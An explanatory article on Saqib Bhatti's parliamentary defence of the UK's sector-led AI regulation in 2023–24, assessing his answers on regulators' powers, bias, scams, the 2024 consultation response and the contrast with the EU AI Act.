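# Saqib Bhatti's defence of the UK's sector-led AI regulation in Parliament, 2023–24

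## What was the UK's approach to AI regulation, and what was Bhatti's part in it?

Saqib Bhatti, a Conservative politician, was the UK's junior minister for tech and the digital economy from 13 November 2023 to 5 July 2024, the last eight months of Rishi Sunak's government. He defended the sector-led approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI), which the government had settled on before he took the post. Under this approach, each existing regulator would deal with AI in its own field using the powers it already had, and ministers would not, for the time being, ask Parliament for a law specific to AI. Critics wanted binding measures, meaning duties on AI developers that a court or regulator could enforce, above all for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

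Much of the argument depended on the difference between regulation and legislation, two words that people often use interchangeably. Regulation is any supervision by public bodies, including under old laws, while legislation is the making of new law by Parliament. A minister could therefore tell MPs that the UK already regulated AI, an opponent could reply that it had no AI law, and both would be telling the truth.

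### How the white paper was meant to work

A white paper sets out British government policy, often ahead of a bill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) on 29 March 2023, when the department was only weeks old. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and shared out its duties, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Ministers had published a first outline of the policy on 18 July 2022, before DSIT existed. The accompanying written statement, recorded in Hansard as *AI* (2022), already used the phrase "pro-innovation".

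DSIT started from the fact that many laws already applied to AI. The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision, data protection law covers the personal information that goes into a system, and product safety law covers some goods that contain AI. But it was unclear how these laws worked together. DSIT gave the example of a hypothetical insurer that wants to set premiums with an algorithm. The firm has to satisfy data protection, equality, consumer and financial services rules at once, without guidance on how they fit together. Other risks might fall outside every regulator's remit.

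The remedy was a set of five principles for all regulators to apply:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
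- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge a decision that harms them.

The last of these was weaker than it looks, because DSIT said its initial approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". A person with a complaint would have to use a route that existing law already offered.

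Regulators were to turn the principles into guidance for their own fields. DSIT reasoned that the danger lies more in how AI is used than in the technology. A chatbot answering customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one helping with medical diagnosis, and a medical regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI regulator would. In another of DSIT's hypothetical examples, a recruitment firm uses software to shortlist candidates. The equality and data protection regulators would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance, which could explain how the firm should check for bias and how a rejected candidate might object. DSIT ruled out a new cross-sector AI regulator because it said this would add complexity and get in the way of existing regulators.

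DSIT gave a central function inside government the job of monitoring AI risks and regulation across all sectors. Its staff would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, compare how different regulators interpreted the principles and tell ministers whether the framework was working. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, they would identify a way to close the gap, for instance by changing a remit. Their work would cover even "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. None of these tasks involved giving orders to companies, and closing a gap would require action by a regulator with the right powers or by Parliament.

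The scheme was hardest to apply to foundation models, large general-purpose systems that other firms adapt for their own products. The same model can be used in a bank, a hospital and a school, so it does not belong to a single sector. DSIT acknowledged the difficulty, promised to give these models particular attention, and said it was "too soon to make decisions about liability" along the chain from developer to user.

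In her foreword to the paper, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, wrote, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation." She argued that rushing to legislate would risk placing undue burdens on businesses. Elsewhere in the paper, DSIT added that rigid requirements would make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

### The duty to "have due regard"

The principles would "initially" have no legal force. Some regulators had told DSIT that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all, so the department anticipated "introducing a statutory duty on regulators" after this first period, "when parliamentary time allows". The duty would require them to have due regard to the principles.

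A duty to have "due regard" to the principles is a mild obligation. A regulator has to show that it took them into account, but it decides for itself what to do next. DSIT said that a regulator might consider a principle properly and conclude that its sector needed no action.

In the white paper, DSIT said it expected to legislate for the duty but gave no date. If monitoring of the first period suggested that the duty was unnecessary, DSIT wrote, "we would not introduce it".

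People tended to leave out the condition when they repeated the plan. Paul Scully, Bhatti's predecessor, told an MP on 4 July 2023 that the proposals included "a statutory duty on regulators in time", without mentioning the condition. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries his answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Four months later Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, reminded Donelan that the government had said it "expected to legislate" for the duty, and complained that the King's Speech, the government's list of bills for the coming year, did not include such a bill. Clark's wording was fair, since anticipating a law means expecting one. MPs who called the white paper a promise of legislation overstated it, though a minister who implied that the government had never planned any would have misrepresented it more.

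The duty also would not have given the critics most of what they were asking for, because it would have bound regulators and placed no new obligation directly on companies training frontier models. In the autumn of 2023, Labour asked for binding rules on those companies, which would have needed a different law.

### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Between the white paper and Bhatti's appointment, the government shifted its attention towards frontier AI. It hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and Donelan reported the results to MPs a week later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union had signed the Bletchley declaration, an agreement that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Donelan also announced an agreement on government-led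 testing of new models before their release, and a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

To do the testing, the government turned its existing frontier AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), with funding for the rest of the decade. The institute studies the risks of advanced models and tests them. It was not a regulator, and its testing depended on the companies' consent. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked whether any mechanism would stop a company that no longer wished to co-operate. Donelan did not name one. She told Clark that "we will eventually have to legislate", but without rushing. That was on 9 November, four days before Bhatti joined her department.

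### Why Bhatti answered on AI

The government's AI minister was Viscount Camrose, not Bhatti. Camrose had been Minister for AI and Intellectual Property since March 2023, when the post was new, as CITMA's *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) noted. But he sat in the House of Lords, and British ministers speak in the House they belong to, so he could not answer MPs' questions about AI in the Commons chamber.

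DSIT's job descriptions for Camrose and Bhatti both included supporting the government's AI programme, in the Lords for Camrose and in the Commons for Bhatti. Camrose's description, reproduced in IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, lists this task first and ends with all of the department's business in the Lords. Bhatti's is on the government's page for his post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*. It has ten items, ranging from online safety and semiconductors to digital identity, and the ninth is support for the AI programme, including the AI Safety Institute.

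Bhatti's post had once carried more responsibility for AI. Before DSIT existed, the post belonged to the culture department and its holder was in charge of the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, according to an earlier official page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy*. By Bhatti's time, AI was one part of a wide brief, and his role was to support the programme in the Commons. Two days after his appointment, he explained to the Commons what the Online Safety Act would require companies to do about fraud.

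Donelan, as an MP and the head of the department, could speak on AI in the Commons, and she made the statement on the Bletchley summit herself. Bhatti, as a junior minister, shared this work and made the next such statement, on the follow-up summit in Seoul, on 23 May 2024. Camrose gave evidence on large language models to a Lords committee in November 2023, alongside DSIT's deputy director of AI regulation.

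Bhatti had been a chartered accountant and president of the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce before he entered Parliament in 2019, and the job was his first ministerial post. He had already raised AI in the Commons on 13 September 2023, when he told the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, that firms in his constituency were changing the way they worked because of AI (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). He asked whether Sunak would use the coming summit to ensure "that appropriate guardrails are put in place to protect society". Sunak agreed that guardrails were necessary and described the existing approach as responsible and proportionate.

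Little can be concluded from Saqib Bhatti's question to the Prime Minister. Government backbenchers often ask friendly questions, and Bhatti was also a vice chairman of his party and an aide in the culture department. "Guardrails" can mean either legislation or guidance. In a comment on his website, he asked for a "proportionate and reasoned approach" to regulating the use of AI, which was close to the white paper's language and did not settle whether he wanted legislation.

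### How far the record gives his own words

Bhatti's statements on AI come from several kinds of record, which differ in how much of the wording was his. In all of them he was giving the government's position. Ministers are bound by collective responsibility, so even his unscripted remarks are poor evidence of what he privately believed.

Bhatti's oral answers come closest to his own words. An MP gives notice of a question, and the minister replies with a prepared text. MPs may then ask supplementary questions "without prior notice" (Parliament's glossary, *Supplementary questions*). Officials brief ministers for these too, but the minister has to choose the words on the spot. Hansard, the official report, is "substantially verbatim". Its editors remove repetitions and obvious mistakes but otherwise keep what the speaker said.

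Ministers can say more in debates. An adjournment debate lets one MP raise a subject and requires a minister to respond for the government, without a vote on any decision. Debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, work in much the same way, on neutrally worded motions. A minister usually brings a speech to either kind of debate, and departs from it when other MPs interrupt or when the opening speaker has made a point that needs a reply. A ministerial statement, such as the one on Seoul, is the most formal kind of spoken contribution. The minister reads out a government text and then takes questions, and is more likely to go beyond the text when answering them.

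Written answers need the most care because, although they carry Bhatti's name, "policy officials draft much of the answers", according to the Civil Service blog's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021). The post also advises colleagues to keep some prepared lines to hand. Officials do this because MPs ask so many written questions, more than 300 on an average sitting day in the Parliament of 2019 to 2021. Ministers give the final approval, as the Cabinet Office confirmed in an answer on Parallel Parliament. A written answer is therefore good evidence of departmental policy but weak evidence of how Bhatti himself would have argued. If the same sentence appears in several answers, the department is repeating its line.

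On 26 February 2024 Bhatti met the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), an informal group of MPs and peers interested in the subject. The group's secretariat published an unofficial account of the meeting, APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024). The secretariat describes it as a "creative transcript", and it leaves out some of the discussion, so it is a fair guide to the topics covered but its wording may not be accurate.

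### Timeline

- **29 March 2023:** DSIT publishes the white paper and opens a consultation on it.
- **21 June 2023:** the consultation closes.
- **13 September 2023:** Bhatti asks the Prime Minister about guardrails for AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** the UK hosts the summit at Bletchley Park and announces the AI Safety Institute.
- **7 November 2023:** the King's Speech contains no AI bill.
- **13 November 2023:** Bhatti becomes a minister.
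- **6 February 2024:** the government publishes its response to the consultation.
- **26 February 2024:** Bhatti discusses the response with the parliamentary group on AI.
- **21–22 May 2024:** the UK and South Korea host the AI summit in Seoul. On the second day Sunak calls a general election.
- **23 May 2024:** Bhatti makes his statement on Seoul to the Commons.
- **4 July 2024:** Labour wins the election. Bhatti keeps his seat and leaves office the next day.

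## Why did he say existing regulators and laws were enough?

Bhatti argued that the law already covered most of the harm AI could do, and that each regulator knew its own field better than a general AI regulator would. He made this case in a written answer on regulators' powers, in oral questions on bias, and in a debate on scams, all during his first ten weeks in office.

### The evidence on regulators' powers

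On 8 November 2023 a senior DSIT official gave evidence to the Commons science committee. An MP followed up with a written question about the department's "evidential basis" for concluding that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and other regulators had enough powers to counter the risks of AI. Bhatti replied on 29 November that the ICO could already deal with many present and future AI risks "within their remit" (Parallel Parliament).

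As evidence, Bhatti listed what regulators had done. The ICO had made AI a priority and written guidance on it. The medicines regulator had published a roadmap for software and AI used as medical devices, and the competition regulator had published a first review of foundation models. But a regulator can publish guidance without having the power to inspect a model or take a product off the market. Bhatti needed to show that each regulator's powers matched the known risks. He cited no comparison of the two, and no case in which a regulator had used its powers against a harmful AI system. The phrase "within their remit" also excluded any risk that no regulator was responsible for.

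At the end of the answer, he said officials were still talking to regulators "to understand their readiness to regulate AI effectively", and that ministers might later extend a regulator's remit or add powers. That fits the white paper's plan to monitor and adjust, but it also means the department reached its conclusion before it had finished checking whether regulators were ready.

Later evidence supports him in part. On 4 February 2026 the equality, data protection and communications regulators appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several of them said their greatest hurdle was a lack of resources rather than of statutory powers. The government had offered regulators £10 million in February 2024. But at a later session, one committee member,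 Baroness Chakrabarti, recalled the same witnesses admitting that none of them could tell a company that a new AI product should not be used, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Regulators may therefore be unable to stop a harmful product from being used, even if they have ample power to punish the company afterwards.

### Bias and the argument that "context matters"

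On 13 December 2023, Patrick Grady of the Scottish National Party (SNP) asked about AI bias against people with protected characteristics (traits covered by the Equality Act, such as race, sex, age and disability). According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023), Bhatti replied that AI systems "should not undermine people's rights or discriminate unfairly" and that regulators were already acting.

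Grady then turned to recruitment, quoting the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body. Its study *Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* found that tools for auditing hiring software were "often inadequate in ensuring compliance with UK Equality Law". Grady asked what the government was doing to make sure that someone assessed the effect of workplace AI on equality. "That is exactly why we had the AI safety summit," Bhatti said, before citing the white paper and repeating his line about rights. This was a poor answer, because the summit had concentrated on frontier AI and the white paper's fairness principle had no legal force, so neither required anyone to check a hiring tool.

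Kirsten Oswald, the SNP spokesperson, told Bhatti that the government's own Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was "liberalising the use of artificial intelligence in decision making" and cutting people's rights to appeal. She asked for the "specific plan" to reduce "encoded bias" (Parallel Parliament, *Kirsten Oswald*, 2023). She had already raised bias in recruitment software that July (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2023).

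Bhatti did not recognise her assessment. He said that "context matters" because the risk of bias depends on what an organisation uses AI for. Regulators would therefore "describe and illustrate what fairness means within their sectors". DSIT would give them guidance, then encourage them to write joint guidance. He said it would work with the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the ICO and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, the bodies in the white paper's recruitment example.

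This argument has considerable merit. An insurer may lawfully charge young drivers more if its risk data support the difference, but an employer that scores young applicants lower will usually need a much better reason. A single definition of fairness for all AI would be wrong for one of them or too vague to help either.

But the "context matters" argument only shows that rules should differ between sectors. It is no objection to a law for one sector, which Parliament can make. The trade unions were working on such a law while Bhatti was in office. The Trades Union Congress had set up a taskforce in September 2023 to manage the drafting of a bill on AI at work, Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*.

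Bhatti also left Oswald's point about appeals unanswered. The data bill did not pass before the 2024 election, but the Labour government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the same rules. Chakrabarti told the human rights committee that most of the old restrictions on automated decisions now covered only the most sensitive personal data. If so, the law now permits more automated decisions, as Oswald had feared. Kanishka Narayan, Labour's AI minister, denied that the Act had removed any rights, saying people could still find out that a decision was solely automated, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

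### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that a woman applies online for a job as a mechanic and receives a rejection within minutes. She suspects that software screened her out. Her suspicion is reasonable, since a model trained on past decisions can reproduce past prejudice, and ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination* gives recruitment for traditionally male roles as an area of particular risk. Three sets of rules might help her:

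| Law | When it applies | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | The tool put her at an unlawful disadvantage because of her sex | Bring a claim against the employer in an employment tribunal |
| Data protection law | The tool processed her personal data | Ask for her data, contest a solely automated decision, complain to the ICO |
| Rules for employment agencies | An agency did the screening | Complain to the agency inspectorate |

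Bhatti was right that existing law covers algorithmic discrimination against job applicants. The government had confirmed in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that the Equality Act protects applicants from it.

Data protection law and equality law overlap but don't cover all the same characteristics. Data protection law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes race and health. Equality law covers race and disability, as well as sex and age, which are not special category data. The ICO could find that the employer had used her data unfairly, but only a tribunal could award her compensation under the Equality Act. The EHRC oversees that Act and can take up cases of wider importance, but it does not rule on each complaint. If the employer did its own screening, the agency inspectorate has no role.

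She could fail to get redress at several points. She may never learn that the employer used AI. If she does, a single rejection proves little. The Law Society of Scotland's *Employment AI programmed for inequality* points out that someone looking only at their own case may not realise it is an example of discrimination. Seeing the pattern requires comparing many applicants, and the employer or its supplier holds those records. Under the Equality Act, the employer has to disprove discrimination once she has produced facts that suggest it, but without the records she may not get that far. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposed a "reverse burden of proof" to help people in her position.

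The employer might also say that a recruiter approved the software's shortlist. The decision would then not be solely automated, and she could lose the right to contest it under data protection law, even if the recruiter had only clicked a button. Or the employer may have bought the tool and not know how it ranks people. The employer is still liable, but may have relied on the kind of audit that the Institute for the Future of Work found inadequate.

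The joint guidance that Bhatti promised could have helped a conscientious employer test its software and shown the applicant where to complain, but it would not have given her the evidence she needed. The regulators' standing arrangements did not make such guidance easy to produce either. The EHRC is not one of the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where regulators of digital services work together. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who wants an AI law, lists the members in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* and argues that several regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all".

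### Scams and the technology-neutral argument

Bhatti gave his longest defence of existing law on 22 January 2024, in an adjournment debate on AI scams called by the Conservative MP Dean Russell. Russell described a mother in Arizona who heard her daughter sobbing on the phone, and then a man demanding money. The sobbing voice was an AI clone, and the daughter was safe. A Canadian couple lost 21,000 Canadian dollars to a caller who had their son's voice and said he was in jail and needed legal fees.

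Bhatti replied that the government had "taken a technology-neutral approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). A technology-neutral law sets rules for conduct or its effects, whatever tool a person uses. His main example was the Online Safety Act 2023, which he said would treat AI-generated material much like "content created by humans". Platforms would have to act against fraud in users' posts, and the largest would also have to keep out fraudulent advertisements. Data protection law restricts scraping personal details from social media, where a scammer might find a nickname or voice recording. The government's data bill would raise the maximum fine for nuisance calls from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever was greater.

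This argument is sound for criminal law. Tricking parents out of their savings is fraud whether the caller uses AI or imitates a voice unaided, and a separate offence of AI fraud would add little. But the laws Bhatti chose fitted Russell's cases badly. Both scams arrived by phone, and the Online Safety Act does not cover ordinary phone calls. Rules on nuisance calls deter firms that a regulator can find and fine, but they do little to deter a gang abroad. Russell had cited a police estimate that over 70% of fraud against UK victims could have an international component.

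The other measures Bhatti listed were more relevant to the problem but had little to do with regulating AI. They included a voluntary charter with large technology firms, a publicity campaign, a new national fraud squad and the blocking of 870 million scam texts. He did not answer Russell's question about how banks and insurers would treat customers who had willingly sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

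Russell also proposed a "Turing clause", named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Anyone using AI and intending to pass it off as human would have to label it clearly. He was open to legislation, guidelines or "simple frameworks", and suggested starting with chatbots run by government departments and their contractors. Bhatti acknowledged the idea without accepting or rejecting it. He said DSIT had published good practice on AI identifiers and "continues to investigate the potential for detecting and labelling AI-generated content".

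That reply addressed a harder problem than the one Russell had raised. It is difficult to tell whether a recording came from a machine, but a company knows when it has put a chatbot on its website and can tell its customers without any new technology. Doubts about detection were therefore no reason to delay that part of the proposal. The clause would still have done little about scams, since a criminal impersonating someone's daughter would not add a label.

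Bhatti does not appear to have answered a Westminster Hall debate on AI regulation. His website lists one on children's smartphones and social media. The closest to the subject was a debate on 16 January 2024 about algorithms that keep showing people what they already agree with, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Filter Bubbles* (2024). He again relied on the Online Safety Act, which lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require platforms to change their algorithms to reduce illegal activity or harm to children. This supports his case better than the phone scams example, because a general law gives a regulator power over the design of a system.

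The same Act later showed where technology-neutral law can fall short. It applies regardless of who or what produced the content, but only to particular kinds of service, including those where users share content with each other and those that search the web. Narayan told the human rights committee in February 2026 that some AI chatbots did neither and so were outside the Act. He called the resulting gap a "theoretical possibility" but said the government had asked Parliament for powers to close it. Ministers sought to extend an existing regime, as the sector-led approach would suggest, but they needed new legislation to do it.

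### The Joint Committee on Human Rights' verdict

In July 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights began examining whether existing law was enough to protect people's rights from AI. It took over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, and published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The committee accepted that many laws may already apply to AI but found the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with gaps that would leave some people harmed and without redress.

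In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its findings, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained partly that UK law applies to AI mainly once someone puts a system to use. That leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer, and regulators cannot test a system before its release or prevent the release. The committee also found that developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that buy their systems, which are often less able to spot a fault.

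It called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, a ban on some uses and a single AI regulator. Several of its proposals would help the rejected mechanic. Organisations would have to say when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect people, and a "human in the loop" would not automatically count as meaningful human involvement. She could also take her concerns to a single body.

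The committee examined the law as it stood in 2026, after Parliament had made changes since Bhatti left office. Its remit is human rights, so it had less reason than a technology department to focus on the cost of new rules. Its finding on redress is still hard for a defender of the white paper to dismiss, because redress was one of the five principles and DSIT had chosen to rely on existing routes.

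Labour ministers kept the core of Bhatti's argument. In a written answer of 23 February 2026 on Parallel Parliament, Narayan wrote that the UK should regulate "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use. The government repeated the point in the Lords on 4 June, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and said it had written to 19 regulators in January to ask for their plans to enable safe innovation with AI. Narayan told the committee that a firm's liability under existing law was the same whether it used AI or an older statistical method.

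This is a fair reply to anyone who believes AI is unregulated in the UK, but it does not answer the committee's objection that regulation at the point of use comes too late and falls on the wrong people. Ministers could still defend the approach by arguing that most risks depend on how AI is used, but they would need to show that existing laws together cover those risks.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had called for in 2023. Narayan pointed to the work on chatbots and to regular reviews within each regime. He said he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole and could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own gaps. More than two years after Bhatti's written answer, the government still could not produce the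 evidence the MP had asked him for.

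## How did he present the February 2024 consultation response?

On 6 February 2024, ten weeks after Bhatti's written answer on regulators' powers, the government replied to the 409 written submissions on the white paper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the sector-led approach and the five principles. But it admitted, as his answer had not, that some regulators were "less prepared" for AI than others and that frontier models did not fit "neatly within the remit of any one regulator".

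### What the government decided

Regulators would share £10 million to build their skills and develop tools for dealing with AI. Ministers also wrote to several of them, asking each to publish a plan by 30 April. The plans were to cover the AI risks in each regulator's field, the steps it was taking, any skills it lacked, and its work for the next 12 months. A steering committee of officials and regulators would start in the spring. DSIT would consult on its register of AI risks and look for gaps in regulators' powers. Narayan still could not produce an analysis of those gaps in 2026.

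Most respondents thought a duty to have due regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates. DSIT decided against one for now, arguing that principles without legal force offered "critical adaptability". It said it would reconsider, partly in light of the April plans. Most respondents also said existing routes to redress were inadequate, because AI harms are hard to spot and going to court is expensive, but DSIT offered no new route.

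The response went further than the white paper on frontier AI. Existing law mostly applies to the organisation using a system, which may struggle to find a fault in the underlying model. DSIT gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased employment records. When a rejected candidate claims discrimination, the law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it had no part in building the tool. The government was raising this objection to its own framework, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights made much the same one in 2026.

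DSIT concluded that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required" in every country. Before legislating, ministers would have to decide that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risk;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary commitments;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
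- binding measures would reduce it significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

These conditions are reasonable, but they include no numbers or dates, so nobody outside government could check whether ministers had met them. DSIT had also nearly conceded the point about legal powers, writing elsewhere in the response that many current laws and remits "may not effectively mitigate" the risks of frontier AI.

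### The meeting of 26 February

Bhatti explained the response most fully when he spoke to the parliamentary group on AI. The group's "creative transcript" is less reliable than Hansard and contains obvious mistakes. In it, Bhatti twice refers to his time "as Secretary of State", a post he never held. The transcript also merges the risk register with the plan for evaluating the framework, which are separate projects in the response, and records BT's request for incident reporting as "instant reporting".

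According to APPG AI, Bhatti had volunteered to attend. He said he had a "personal mission" to make people talk about AI's opportunities as much as its risks. He said he had once spent nine-tenths of a media interview on the opportunities, but all the headlines were about the risks.

Bhatti was more confident about regulators than his department, DSIT, was. After meeting the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, he said that the key regulators were ready to deal with AI in their sectors. The forum's members are the data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators, all of which told MPs that they were well placed to respond to AI, so they were poor evidence about the regulators DSIT considered "less prepared". Bhatti also said regulators "must" set out their plans by the end of April, although ministers had only asked them to.

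### Standards and reporting without enforcement

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs the group, agreed with Bhatti that technical standards were important, but asked how standards for testing, audit and risk management could become established "unless you mandate them in some shape or form". He compared the voluntary system to expecting firms to follow guidelines without giving regulators the means to hold them to account.

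Bhatti replied that the emphasis on regulators would "compel them to deliver". He said the government was not opposed to legislating and accepted that binding measures would come eventually, but that introducing them now "would risk derailing the progress we're making in innovation". He gave no example of a product or investment that a binding measure would have put at risk. Clement-Jones had asked what power a regulator would have over a company, but Bhatti addressed only the pressure that asking for a plan puts on the regulator.

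Zoe Webster, BT's AI director, had already given the meeting a reason to think some binding rules would help innovation. She liked much of the response, including the risk register, but said companies were confining AI to internal uses because they were nervous about putting it in front of customers. They had seen the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swear and criticise the company, and Air Canada's chatbot give a customer answers that contradicted the airline's policy. She said suppliers trying to sell AI to BT struggled to answer "very basic questions" about their own systems, and she expected smaller buyers to find it even harder to get answers.

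Webster said BT would support mandatory reporting and "model cards", standard summaries of what a model does and where it falls short. She wanted the government to make the Bletchley commitments compulsory "sooner rather than later". Developers and the businesses using their systems would also have to report incidents, so that other firms could avoid repeating them. BT had an interest in this because, as a buyer, it would benefit from its suppliers' disclosures. Still, a large company was telling the minister that too little regulation was holding back its use of AI, a possibility he had not allowed for in his argument about derailing innovation.

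Bhatti said trust would grow as standards developed. He cited the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software, as a lesson in "blind faith in technology". Horizon better supported Webster's side, because the defendants had struggled to get information about the software's faults. He then turned to skills, describing government-funded boot camps and his brother's move from pharmacy into tech. The transcript contains no answer from him on mandatory reporting.

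### What would binding measures contain?

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what future rules for frontier AI would look like. Bhatti referred him to the consultation response and said that, with his officials present, he would not share his personal opinion.

He could have said a good deal about DSIT's proposals without giving a personal opinion. The department had proposed to regulate only the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It would identify them by the computing power used in training, combined with tests of what a model could do in risky areas. Their duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks and meeting corporate governance standards. DSIT had yet to decide who would enforce the duties, whether a regulator could halt a model's development, and when to restrict the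 open release of models. It promised an update by the end of 2024.

Bhatti warned developers that the government would not "stand idly by" if they stopped taking part in voluntary testing. This was firmer than Donelan's reply to Matt Rodda in November but, like her, he did not say what mechanism the government would use.

Three months later there were signs that the voluntary system was under strain. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted reports that the AI Safety Institute was having trouble getting access to companies' unreleased models, and said this was "a major concern" if accurate. In its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's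 reasons, which ministers could have done without a new law.

David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London, objected that the white paper treated all five principles alike. He argued that safety and fairness partly depend on technical choices, while accountability and transparency depend on how an organisation runs itself. As a compromise, the government could impose strict requirements for accountability and transparency and leave engineers free to innovate. DSIT was waiting partly because early rules might quickly become out of date, but a duty to keep records or put a named person in charge goes out of date more slowly than a technical limit.

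Bhatti answered that the government could not "afford to prioritise one over the other", and listed its progress on safety, skills and standards. He seems to have thought Leslie was asking which principles mattered most, but the proposal was about which ones to enforce first. Sarah Reynolds of EY Law asked about redress through product liability law, which the EU was extending to software. Bhatti answered just as briefly, calling liability "a really important point" and saying discussions were continuing.

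### The contrast with the EU AI Act

Bhatti told the group that the UK's approach was "very different" from that of the EU, "where they've just legislated". The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with heavier duties at the higher levels, and sets specific requirements for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed the text in December 2023, and the EU formally adopted it in May 2024.

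To support the contrast, he described meeting members of the European Parliament in his third week in the job. One of them, a rapporteur (a member who steers a bill through that parliament), had worked on the AI Act. Bhatti said the rapporteur told him that the UK had got it right, and that he nearly fell off his chair. He did not name the rapporteur, and the story is unconfirmed. Even if he remembered it exactly, a compliment from one politician would be weak evidence. He said he had heard similar praise from DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company, but DeepMind is one of the developers that binding measures would have covered.

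Donelan had drawn the same contrast before the Commons science committee on 13 December 2023, citing industry's reaction to the EU's AI Act as a warning against a "lurch to legislate" (UK Parliament's transcript). The two policies were closer than either minister implied. The Act's requirements also depend on how people use AI, and DSIT's outline of future duties for frontier developers resembled the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The policies differed mainly on timing and legal force, as the EU had settled its duties in law and would phase them in by mid-2026, while the UK wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

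The Commons science committee saw drawbacks in the EU's AI Act, which critics had said was prescriptive and risked being enforced unevenly across member states. The committee said the UK was entitled to its own approach. That supports Bhatti's case for diverging from the EU, but not his description of the British policy as "world leading".

### His written answers on the response

Four days before the meeting, Bhatti answered a written question about AI in government departments. In the answer, listed on his website, he pointed to a commitment in the consultation response that departments would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing how and why a public body uses algorithms in its decisions. In another answer listed there, on AI risk assessment, he began by saying that the right plan for any risk "depends on the nature of the risk itself", which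 repeats the "context matters" argument in terms too general to disagree with.

Bhatti also answered an MP's follow-up question on 14 May, in a reply published by Parallel Parliament, about whether departments had agreed the detailed policy and when they would have to comply. He said the first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and HMRC, the tax authority.

The standard was a small test of whether a requirement could work without a statute. In March 2024 a group of campaigners, academics and unions had doubted it. Their letter, Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), urged ministers to write the requirement into the data bill then before Parliament. At first events bore them out. Public bodies had published seven records by the time of the response and added only two during 2024 before The Guardian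 took up the subject, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*

Government bodies then sped up, publishing almost 30 records in about two months, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (February 2025). By then the government had also added the requirement to its rules for approving departments' technology spending. So a rule without a statute can work, at least when the body imposing it controls the money, but DSIT had no such control over AI companies.

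### The £10 million and the April plans

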